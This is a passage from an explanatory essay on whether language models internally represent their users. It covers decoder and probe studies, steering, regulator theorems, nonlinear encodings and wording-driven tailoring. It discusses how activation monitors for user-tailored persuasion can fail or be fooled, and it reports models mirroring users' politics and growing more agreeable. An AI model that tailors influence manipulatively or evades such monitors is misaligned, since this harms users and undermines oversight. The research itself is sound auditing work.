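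They then judge any proposed reading of the activations by two criteria. Consistency means that the reading matches the revealed belief. Control means that changing the activations so that the reading goes from "female" to "male" also changes the model's answers, for instance from dresses to suits. These criteria test extraction and use against the model's behaviour rather than the user's true attributes.

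The researchers studied two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Conversations kept for the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SynthSys | Background notes that reveal one of 80 attributes, each followed by a question to which it is relevant | 78,964 of 399,232 |
| SelfDescribe | Stereotypical self-descriptions that hint at gender, country, occupation or religion, each followed by a request for a Wikipedia-style biography box | 2,666 of 4,000 |
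| PRISM | Real conversations with chatbots, by people who had filled in a survey about themselves | For gender, those in which two follow-up requests gave the same result |

The filtering shown in the last column affects how far the results generalize. In the two synthetic datasets, the researchers kept only conversations in which the model's answers assumed the intended value of the user attribute. This left about a fifth of the SynthSys conversations. In many of the discarded conversations, the model may have ignored the attribute or the question may have been badly written. In some others, the attribute may have changed the answer too subtly for the judge to notice. The experiments do not cover these subtle cases, which would matter most to an auditor of political advice.

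In real conversations, asking the 8B model for a story about the user created the belief it was supposed to reveal. The main character was almost always a woman, whoever the user was. Asking for a biography box or an obituary worked better for gender on the 8B model, but the researchers found no sufficiently neutral request for any other attribute or for the 70B model.

### What the decoder could read

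Choi and colleagues used an earlier method, LatentQA, rather than relying on linear probes. In LatentQA, a copy of the language model learns to answer questions in plain English about activations that researchers insert into its input. They trained this decoder on SynthSys, using activations from only the user's question, because activations from the background note would have revealed the answer. They left six attributes, including gender and age group, out of training to test whether the decoder could handle new ones. In terms of usable information, this is a far larger class of readers than the weighted sums that linear probes use.

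On the PRISM conversations, the decoder named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders. This supports the view that the decoder picks up the model's assumption about the user and not just the user's actual gender. The comparison with the probe is not entirely fair, because the probe's input was only five positions just before the model's reply, while the decoder's was the user's whole last message. However, unlike the decoder, the probe was trained on PRISM conversations.

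These figures are modest for a safeguard. An alarm that disagreed with the model's revealed belief in 27% of conversations would often report the wrong assumption, and the researchers had already excluded conversations in which that belief was unclear.

On the 70B model, the decoder identified the user's actual gender in 47% of conversations. Asking the model directly succeeded in 26% with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, which would strengthen the case for reading activations, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Asking the 8B model directly often worked well for attributes that models discuss more freely than gender.

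### Why reading was easier than steering

One decoder read a single middle layer of the model and another read all the layers, but neither was clearly better on reading tasks. To test whether the decoders could be used to control the model's answers, the researchers adjusted the activations in 20 small steps so that the decoder would report a different attribute, then let the model answer from the adjusted activations. The answers gradually shifted to the new attribute with the all-layer decoder but mostly did not with the single-layer decoder, even though its reading changed.

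Two variants of the method also read well but steered poorly. A decoder trained on LatentQA's original, more general data read the self-descriptions almost perfectly but was much worse at steering. A decoder that read other intermediate quantities, the keys and values a model uses to retrieve information from earlier text, read about as well as the standard one but failed to steer. The dashboard probes had shown a similar gap between reading and steering.

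One possible explanation is that each new token can draw on the user's message at every layer, so changing one middle layer leaves the copies in earlier layers unchanged. This cannot be the full explanation, because the decoder that read keys and values covered every layer and still could not steer.

Even the all-layer decoder would be an imperfect monitor. During steering, its output switched to the new attribute almost at once, while the model's behaviour changed over several steps. The two matched fairly closely for gender but less well for other attributes. Partway through steering, an auditor relying on the decoder would have concluded that the model represented the user as being from Lebanon, when its answers still fit someone from Switzerland.

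A separate test gave more encouraging results. The researchers traced which neurons most influenced the country that the model put in a biography box, and picked out 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then strengthened one set while the model processed a self-description, such as one that mentioned a bowl of kimchi stew. The model's answers moved toward the chosen country, and so did the decoders' readings, although the decoders' training had included no changes of this kind. The single-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one. At least for a stereotyped attribute that the model is about to write down, a few neurons can have a large effect, and a decoder can detect it.

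Choi and colleagues add that more than one representation can pass both tests, and that passing does not guarantee that a representation is the model's "true" representation of the user, which "may not even be a well-defined object". They accept a reading if it predicts behaviour across many interventions. That standard is reasonable for most purposes, but it depends on which behaviours the researchers thought to check. For example, a reading that predicts what a model writes in an obituary may not predict which argument it chooses about inheritance tax.

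The same organisation also tried to make the decoder easier to inspect. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts a bottleneck between the model and the decoder. At each token, an encoder describes the activation using at most 16 concepts from a learned list of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those concepts. With enough training, the decoder matched LatentQA on questions about the user's gender and age, which were not among the user attributes it was trained on. An auditor can look up which concepts were active, but their labels can be puzzling. In one conversation with a male user, the relevant concepts were labelled "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'", so an auditor searching for a concept called "male user" might have missed them.

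The bottleneck, a short list of concepts, also lost information that the activations contained. When Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck in a test with one type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving harmful instructions), the decoder recognised the harmful request more than three times as often.

### Whether skilled tailoring requires a user model

If a language model could not tailor its influence well without a representation of the user, an auditor who showed that no such representation existed could rule out the more skilful kinds of influence. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, that seems to support this premise. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) quotes it as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator acts on a system to keep some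 outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. If the system is a user and the outcome is her support for a tax, the theorem seems to imply that a good persuader must be a model of her.

The proof shows much less than this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it relies on several strong assumptions and shows only that a regulator which makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call that fixed rule a model, even if it prescribes the same action in every state. For a chatbot, the "model of the user" would then just be the rule that decides which user gets which answer. That rule is the tailoring itself, and the theorem doesn't show anything about what happens inside the chatbot. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025)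 adds that real settings are very unlikely to meet the theorem's premises.

A more recent version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), proves that an agent regulates its environment well exactly when an observer can interpret the agent's states as beliefs about that environment, which the agent updates as it receives new input. The paper is explicit that this interpretation is possible, not required. An observer may always be able to describe a good persuader as having beliefs about its listener, but that description does not identify which activations to probe.

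Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about an agent that receives a goal, sees the full current state of its environment and chooses an action. Goals can have several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules do not change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

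From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can work out how the environment behaves. She offers the agent a choice between two goals that exclude each other, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. Enough of these choices pin down P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of her estimate P̂ is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

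Suppose an argument persuades a certain type of user half the time (P = 0.5), and the agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate. If it does this for goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate of P is off by at most 0.11. For goals of up to two steps, the limit is 0.75, which rules out no value of P. An agent that can pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. In a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

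They also prove that the result does not hold for agents that aim only at the immediate next outcome. No procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent always chooses optimally, because, roughly, it only needs to know which action is best, not how likely each action is to work. Training that rewards single replies, as in the therapy conversations of Williams and colleagues, resembles this case. A persuader that plans over weeks of conversation is closer to the agents in the main theorem.

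Several of the assumptions fit people badly. A user cannot unhear an argument, and a chatbot sees only what she types. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, which removes the second problem.

For an auditor, a more important gap is that the original theorem does not show that the model forms an estimate of the particular user it is talking to, which is what a probe on activations is meant to detect. The theorem is about how an environment responds to actions, and it takes the agent's view of the current state as given. Applied to persuasion, it would show that a skilled agent has information about how each type of user reacts to each argument. A model could store that information in its weights, where it would be the same in every conversation. Richens and colleagues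 also stress that they prove that the information exists, not that the agent uses it for planning. Since they recover it from the agent's choices, their proof does not show whether any probe could find it in the activations.

An example from Daniel Dennett suggests that a system may behave skilfully without the representation one would expect. He recalled a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet no line of the program stated such a rule, and the habit resulted from how its parts worked together. Similarly, an auditor might correctly say that a chatbot "thinks lonely people should hear emotional arguments" but find no internal state with that content.

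Dennett's example shows that a description of a system's behaviour can be accurate without corresponding to any separate item inside the system. This applies better to the model's habits than to the user's attributes. The chess program has the same habit in every game, so the habit can be built into the code. But the user's loneliness varies between conversations, so if it affects the answer, something in the activations must vary with it, by the data-processing argument. A probe might therefore detect the loneliness even if no probe could detect the model's policy of exploiting it.

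In 1981, Ned Block imagined a more extreme example, a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass for an intelligent speaker, though it only looks up replies. Such a table could also store, for each possible opening message, the reply most likely to persuade the sort of person who writes it. The machine would then tailor its replies to users without classifying any of them as old, anxious or conservative.

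The data-processing argument still holds for this machine, because the row it looks up depends on the user. A reader with its own list of which people produce which rows could recover their attributes, but a linear probe on the row number would be useless. The example is also compatible with Richens and colleagues' result. Their procedure uses only the machine's choices, so if the table met their conditions, an observer could recover an accurate model of the environment even though the machine's only working part is an index. Block's machine therefore shows that even skilful behaviour does not logically imply any particular internal organisation.

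It does not show that a real language model could work this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens, and no computer could store a row for each, even if only a tiny fraction of them made sense. A language model has a limited number of weights and has to give good answers to messages it has never seen, so it has to treat many different messages alike. Grouping them by the kind of person who writes them is an efficient way to do that, and would tend to produce the shared, reusable features that probes detect. But a model could also group messages by topic, tone or dialect and still tailor its answers quite well.

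Which of these happens probably depends on the kind of tailoring. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* tested five models on two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a language model. With the conversations as context, four of the five became more agreeable when giving personal advice, and a condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. The models mirrored a user's political views more closely only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. This is a correlation, and echoing someone's politics is a crude form of tailoring, but it suggests that an alarm is more likely to work for political mirroring, which seems to depend on an estimate of the user, than for a general tendency to agree, which may not need one.

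## User information that is distributed or nonlinearly encoded

A model that estimates its user's politics may hold the estimate in a form that a probe misses. The encoding may be nonlinear, so that no weighted sum of activations recovers the estimate, or distributed, so that no single place holds it. An encoding can have either property without the other. A nonlinear encoding can use as few as two numbers, and a weighted sum can recover information spread over thousands.

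### The exclusive-or example

Suppose a model's activations contain two signals during a conversation about politics. The claim signal c is +1 if the model's last claim was right-wing and −1 if it was left-wing. The response signal r is +1 if the user agreed with that claim and −1 if not. All four combinations of c and r are equally common.

| Claim | User's response | User's leaning |
|---|---|---|
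| Left-wing (c = −1) | Agrees (r = +1) | Left |
| Left-wing (c = −1) | Disagrees (r = −1) | Right |
| Right-wing (c = +1) | Agrees (r = +1) | Right |
| Right-wing (c = +1) | Disagrees (r = −1) | Left |

Neither signal alone is related to the user's leaning, because left-leaning and right-leaning users hear the same mix of claims and agree with half of them. Together, the signals determine the leaning by exclusive-or, meaning that the user leans left when exactly one signal is +1.

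A linear probe for "this user leans right" has the form p = σ(w₁c + w₂r + b). Let t be +1 for a right-leaning user and −1 for a left-leaning one, so that t = c × r. If all weights start at zero, training changes w₁ in proportion to the average of t × c. Since t × c = c² × r = r, and r averages zero, w₁ stays at zero, as do w₂ and b by similar reasoning. The loss has only one minimum, so no other starting point would lead to a better probe. The probe gives every user a probability of one half, and the linearly usable information is 0 bits, although the two signals together contain the full 1 bit.

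A linear classifier with weights chosen purely for accuracy does somewhat better. It can get three of the four cases right by predicting "left" only for users who reject a right-wing claim, but no linear classifier can get all four. That would require the weighted sums for the two right-leaning cases and those for the two left-leaning cases to have totals of opposite sign, but both totals equal 2b. A classifier that can multiply the signals is correct every time.

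People also use sarcasm and double negatives, each of which reverses what a reply seems to mean. If the user's leaning depends on the product of n such signals, again with all combinations equally common, the best straight cut has an accuracy of

1/2 + C(n − 1, m) / 2ⁿ

where m is (n − 1)/2 rounded down, and C(n − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n − 1. This gives 75% for two or three signals, 62% for ten and 54% for a hundred. A reader that multiplies all the signals stays at 100%.

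The example is a worst case because it depends on a perfect balance. If 60% of the model's claims were right-wing, agreeing would be evidence that a user leaned right, and a linear probe would detect it. A model also has to combine the signals before it can act on them. It scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final activation, after rescaling. A nonlinear encoding can therefore hide the user's leaning in the middle layers, but by the last layer the leaning's effect on word choice has to appear in these weighted sums, though an auditor would still need to know which words to check.

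### The Othello board

The best-known claim that a language model encodes something nonlinearly comes from a study of Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million random but legal games. The training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions, yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

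The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer, which can compute an exclusive-or, were wrong about only 1.7%, compared with about 25% on the random network. The activations seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

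Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding of the board by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes were 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% with black, white and empty. Black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so a disc's colour is an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is.

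The model also used this representation. When the researchers added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven other language models also learned the board layout.

Similarly, in the political example, an auditor who probed for "leans right" would find nothing and might conclude that the model ignored the user's politics or encoded them nonlinearly, even though linear probes for "the claim is right-wing" and "the user agrees" would both work perfectly. The encoding would seem nonlinear only because of the concept the auditor chose, and nothing in training pushes a model to sort people by survey researchers' categories.

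Finding the right concept is much harder for people than for Othello, where the rules suggest only a few candidates. Even the right concept may explain only part of the behaviour. Late in the game, the Othello model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe could first read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough once few squares are empty. But editing the model's representation of the board still changed its moves at that stage, so it seems to have used both the shortcuts and the board representation.

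### Features that need several directions

Some features are linear but need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days to a date. A linear probe with separate weights for each day can still read the day, because a straight line can separate any point on a circle from the others. A single direction can't distinguish all the days, because projecting the circle onto a line makes some of them nearly overlap.

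Such shapes are easy to over-interpret. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a smooth ring through the activations for the seven days and tested whether the points between days meant anything. When they moved an early activation around the ring at a constant speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Mentioning an early or late hour shifted the activation toward a neighbouring day, as the 2024 work had suggested, but by at most 6.3 of the 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation along the ring barely changed the hour the model predicted. If models encode a user's age in the same way, an auditor who fits a curve through activations for 20-, 40- and 60-year-olds can't assume that a point between the last two means 50.

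Stronger cases of nonlinearity come from smaller networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites work by Csordás and others on small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored successive symbols at different scales instead of giving each its own direction. The same paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model nonlinearly encoding a variable that affects its behaviour.

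*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) may have found nonlinearly encoded information, though in answers to short exercises rather than facts about a user. It examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as naming a word's first letter, when researchers add them to its activations. The researchers tried to read the answers from the model's layers in 72 combinations of model and task. The model's own output weights were enough in 61 of them, and adding a simple learned correction was enough in one more. Five required a small neural network and none of these methods worked in the remaining five, so nonlinear encoding was the exception.

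### Information spread over neurons and positions

A model has to represent far more properties than an activation has entries. The superposition hypothesis explains how it could do so, by using directions that are almost perpendicular. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular. But two random directions typically have a cosine of only around 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so there is room for a huge number of almost perpendicular ones. Because these directions overlap slightly, reading one property also picks up a little of every other active property. This interference is tolerable if few properties are active at once.

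Under superposition, a single neuron contributes to many unrelated properties, so an auditor who inspects neurons one at a time may never find one for "older user". A linear probe avoids this problem by combining the entries. Suppose that each of the 4,096 entries is higher for older users by just 0.05 standard deviations, and that the entries otherwise vary independently. The best guess from any one entry is right about 51% of the time. If the probe adds up all the entries, the gap between the groups grows to 0.05 × √4096 = 3.2 standard deviations, and accuracy rises to almost 95%.

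The same reasoning applies to positions in the text, but there it puts the auditor at a disadvantage, because most probes read only one position. If the same 0.2-standard-deviation gap appears independently at 200 positions, a probe that reads one position is right 54% of the time, while one that pools all 200 is right 92% of the time. Pooling is simple when the auditor knows that every position carries the same signal. Otherwise the probe needs a separate weight for each position, and the auditor needs many more labelled conversations to fit them.

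A forum post from 2026, *What gives you away*, traces how information about a user moves between positions. Its author started with 48 neutral messages about topics like travel and cooking, and changed one feature at a time, such as by adding an emoji or removing punctuation, to make 520 pairs. The author measured how far each change shifted the readings of linear probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood in Llama-3.2-3B.

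Emojis had the largest effect on gender. One emoji moved the probe's reading by an average of 0.62 in log-odds (the probe's output before conversion to a probability), compared with 0.035 for random edits. This changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar raised the education estimate. Expanding contractions, such as "I'm" to "I am", had almost no effect on any estimate. The pattern was similar in three larger models.

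To locate the information, the author used activation patching, copying activations from the run on one message into the run on the other, one layer at a time, and measuring how much of the difference in the probe's reading remained. The difference was mostly at the edited words in early layers and later moved to the final token, where the probes read it. The median crossing point was around layer 16 of the model's 28 for emojis and explicit statements about the user. For contractions it was around layer 6, though that edit barely changed the probes' readings.

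A probe that reads the final token too early would therefore miss much of what an emoji conveys. The patching results also cover only information that eventually reaches a linear probe, as the author acknowledges, so they can't show whether other information about the user stays where it was or takes a nonlinear form. The probes classified neutral messages as male with a probability of 0.94, and "as a mum of three" lowered this only to about 0.5, so the shifts are probably more trustworthy than the absolute probabilities.

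### Users as subspaces

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, divides descriptions of users into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with several subcategories. It finds that a model encodes these as low-dimensional subspaces (planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) rather than as one generic "user" direction. A user's position along directions in these subspaces predicted whether the model would refuse a given prompt, and pushing the activations along those directions changed the model's inferred profile of the user. An alarm that monitored one direction would miss most of this structure, though a set of linear probes could cover it.

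In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how small such a subspace can be. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation, covering 13 attributes such as income, political orientation and intent. They then trained two linear maps. One compresses the activation at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, and the other adds those numbers to the activations of a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusted the maps until the copy's answers about the user matched the original's.

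On all three models tested, linear probes could read almost as much from the 128 numbers as from the full activation, which was 32 times as large. The 128 numbers were also better for steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, pushing along directions in this smaller space changed the model's answers about the targeted attribute in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for an equally strong push along directions from the full activation. The pushes in the smaller space also changed answers about the 12 other attributes in 37% of cases, so the attributes were far from separate.

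This result differs in one respect from that of the ICML paper. The directions for the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance for errors and style of interaction almost coincided, with an average cosine of 0.91. Models may merge attributes that call for the same caution while keeping others separate. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that refusal, the behaviour both papers examine, also involves more than one direction.

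Holmov and colleagues also found that linear probes can fail simply because of their training data. Probes trained on messages in which users gave explicit cues about themselves scored 0.99 on similar messages, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on what Llama inferred about users in natural conversations. Linear probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on the same inferences. An auditor who used only the first set of probes might have wrongly suspected a nonlinear encoding.

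An auditor can find out how many directions carry an attribute by training a probe, deleting its direction from the activations, training another on what is left, and repeating until no probe beats chance. Deleting only the first direction may leave the attribute readable from the others. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applies this procedure to the personas that an assistant adopts, such as one that replies in Chinese. In the exclusive-or example, the procedure would stop before deleting anything because the first probe performs at chance, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the activations contained nothing about the user's leaning.

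### The cost of stronger readers

Stronger probes, such as neural networks that take in every layer and position, would solve the exclusive-or problem and could pool weak signals. But a probe strong enough to decode anything can also compute the answer from the text, even if the model has not. The lowest layer still holds nearly all of the user's text, so a powerful probe there is a text classifier. It would predict the user's age from the activations of any model that received the text, even one with random weights.

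*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. Nonlinear probes were more accurate but did not change the paper's conclusions.

Steering might seem to solve the problem, since a probe that works out the answer by itself should not be able to control the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this isn't so if the researcher can use any function to translate between activations and concepts. The method they examine, causal abstraction, tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, such as "classify the user as old or young, then choose the argument for that group". It has four steps:

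1. Learn a reversible map that rewrites the activations so that some of the new numbers stand for the algorithm's variable, here the age group.
2. Run the model on one user's text, and replace those numbers with the ones from another user's run.
3. Convert the result back into activations and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. The key assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complex map can then, in effect, identify the exact input and select an activation that leads to the required output, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to be able to produce the answer.

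Their experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, a complex map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. An auditor who used such maps could find apparent evidence that an untrained network classifies its users by age and chooses arguments accordingly.

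Some checks reduce this problem. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, so an auditor should test a reader on kinds of users and wording that were absent from its training data. Li and colleagues also ran their Othello probes on a random network, and the large gap between the two results is the main reason to trust the nonlinear probes' results. Training the reader on randomly assigned labels shows how much it can memorise. But researchers have not agreed on how to weigh a reader's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

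If a powerful reader with plenty of data finds no user information, that is better evidence of absence than a linear probe's failure. However, finding the information with a powerful reader is weaker evidence that the model itself uses it than finding it with a linear probe.

### Evidence that most features are linear

One reason to expect linear encodings is that the components of each layer start by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can use a linear feature immediately but need further computation to use a nonlinear one. The Othello board and most of the function-vector tasks also turned out to be linear. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability more closely than the accuracy of nonlinear maps did. This inclines them toward the linear view, though they say they cannot formally justify the inference. However, *Linearly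 Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could predict many, but not all, attributes of things such as occupations.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026) provide some of the best evidence about users in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave five models matched conversations with and without demographic cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and then asked for film recommendations. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, for instance about race and age, the change in the activations was roughly the sum of the changes that each caused alone, as it would be with linear features. But the change in the recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. So even when the changes in activations are additive, an auditor can't work out their combined effect on the recommendations by adding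 up their separate effects.

This evidence has a selection effect because researchers mostly use linear tools, which are more likely to find linear features. It also comes from models that were not trained to evade probes, and such training could favour other encodings. Garg objects that even accurate probes may detect little more than wording, so their accuracy doesn't establish a linear user representation.

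The low scores of the linear probes that Neplenbroek and colleagues trained on real conversations are therefore hard to interpret. The models may have inferred little about these users, or they may have encoded what they inferred in a form that linear probes could not read. An auditor trying to distinguish these explanations would need to run linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations, compare both with a classifier given only the text, and repeat the test on a network with random weights. The comparison would be most useful for traits such as susceptibility to flattery, which a model may well represent in a way that no auditor has thought to probe for.

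## Tailoring driven by wording and context, without a picture of the person

A probe may also find no estimate of the user's politics because the model never made one. Left-leaning and right-leaning users could still get different answers, since they phrase their questions differently and object to different things. In cue-driven tailoring, something in the user's text changes the answer without the model first judging what the person is like. The model may have learned in training to link the cue to certain answers, it may answer as is usual in the kind of conversation the text resembles, or it may respond to the user's reactions as the conversation goes on.

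### Learned links between wording and answers

Suppose requests containing "maybe" or "could we" tended to get replies in plainer words in a model's training data. The reason need not involve who wrote the requests. People may answer casual messages casually, or annotators may have preferred gentle replies to tentative questions. Training then adjusts the weights so that the activations at "maybe" make short, common words slightly more likely in the answer. When a new user writes "maybe", the same weights make the answer a little plainer.

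Such a link responds to the cue whoever supplies it. A man who hedges gets the plainer answer, and a woman who writes bluntly does not. But if women hedge more often than men, women get plainer answers on average. The earlier definition counts this as tailoring on gender. The average difference is

gap = (share of women who use the cue − share of men who use it) × effect of the cue

If 60% of women and 40% of men hedged, and hedging made answers simpler by half a school grade, women's answers would be 0.1 grades simpler than men's on average. So a strong response to a cue may produce only a small difference between groups, though the response could matter a good deal to someone whose writing always includes that cue.

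This complicates the proposed alarm. A gender probe might well respond to hedging, because hedging is evidence of gender. But if the auditor pushed the activations along the probe's gender direction, the answer might not change, because the model responds to "maybe" with plainer words without using that direction. She would then conclude that gender had no influence on the answer.

### Continuing a familiar kind of conversation

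Language models can pick up a task from the text in front of them without any change to their weights. After three English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will translate the fourth. One explanation of this ability, called in-context learning, is that the model implicitly infers what kind of text it is continuing. If k is the kind of text, x the text so far and y what comes next, then

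P(y | x) = Σ_k P(k | x) · P(y | x, k)

In words, the model's prediction is a blend of the predictions for each kind of text, weighted by how likely each kind is.

In a simplified example, every conversation about inheritance tax is either a seminar or a chat between friends, and both are equally common. Replies open with a statistic 80% of the time in seminars and 20% in chats, so without any cue the chance of an opening statistic is 50%. If the user writes "tbh", which is three times as common in chats, the probability of a chat rises to 75% and the chance of an opening statistic falls to 35%. A second, independent cue of the same strength raises the probability of a chat to 90% and lowers the chance of an opening statistic to 26%. Two users who ask the same question therefore tend to get different arguments because their messages resemble different kinds of conversation.

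The formula describes only the model's predictions, so a model could match it without computing P(k | x) as a separate quantity. If a model did compute P(k | x), a probe might find it, but it would be an estimate of the kind of conversation. How much this reveals about the user depends on the kind. "A chat between friends" reveals very little, whereas "a frightened patient asking strangers for help" is already close to a picture of a person. There is no sharp boundary between inferring the kind of text and inferring the kind of user, and a model could do some of both.

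### Hedged and direct requests

The most direct evidence on wording comes from *It's How You Ask*, by Katherine Van Koevering and Anjalie Field. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. The hedged version had features that linguists have found more often in women's writing: hedges such as "I think", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" and "our" instead of "I" and "my", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The direct version avoided these features, as men's writing more often does.

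They gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The hedged requests tended to get more readable documents with shorter words. The pattern was clearest for emails, weaker for job applications (where Mistral showed little of it) and weakest for the few resignation letters. GPT-4's documents for hedged requests were also less formal. On a scale that compares noun-like with verb-like words, they averaged 60.2 instead of 63.1 for emails and 66.0 instead of 67.7 for job applications. The paper describes the answers to hedged requests as shorter too, but this is its least secure result. The difference appeared mainly in GPT-4's emails, and a second experiment found no significant difference in length for any type of document.

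That second experiment compared wording with an explicit sign of gender. Van Koevering and Field added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to both versions of each request. These are the averages for job applications:

| Measure | Hedged, woman's name | Hedged, man's name | Direct, woman's name | Direct, man's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 281 | 287 | 285 | 283 |
| Letters per word | 5.26 | 5.27 | 5.38 | 5.43 |
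| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 34.15 | 34.35 | 31.02 | 30.36 |
| School grade level | 13.35 | 13.21 | 13.72 | 13.73 |

Changing the wording altered the grade level by about 0.4, while changing the name had no significant effect on any measure for any type of document. An auditor who tested for gender bias only by swapping names would have found none.

Van Koevering and Field then checked whether GPT-4 was simply mirroring the style of the request. On any measure, the request's score explained at most 34% of the variation in the answer's score, and at most 8% on measures of style such as formality. Hedges and similar features that reappeared in the answers explained only some of the differences. The hedged requests contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers as the direct ones, yet the answers were about equally polite. Van Koevering and Field conclude that simple mirroring cannot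 account for the results.

That conclusion is probably too strong for formality. The two versions of the email requests differed by 15 points in formality and the answers by only about 3, so a model that carried over a fifth of the difference would produce the whole gap. A link that weak would still explain little of the overall variation, much of which presumably comes from the different tasks. The distinction matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because mirroring is itself a form of cue-driven tailoring.

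The effect on real users is likely to be much smaller than the effect in the table. Raters agreed that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task, but they scored the hedged versions at 3.35 out of 5 for realism and the direct ones at 4.33. One rewrite turned a short request to improve a sailing instructor's cover letter into four sentences with two tag questions. Only about 5% of full-sentence prompts in WildChat contain a hedge. If women hedged twice as often as men, and a single hedge had the effect of the whole rewrite, the average gap in job applications would be about 0.01 school grades.

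The study also measured documents rather than anyone's beliefs, so it shows tailoring but not influence. In a small and incomplete test, GPT-4 compared 105 pairs of documents and rated the author as more competent in the direct version 25 times and in the hedged version 11 times, with 67 ties. Such a difference would affect the employer who reads the application more than the user who asked for it.

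### Whether wording stands in for gender

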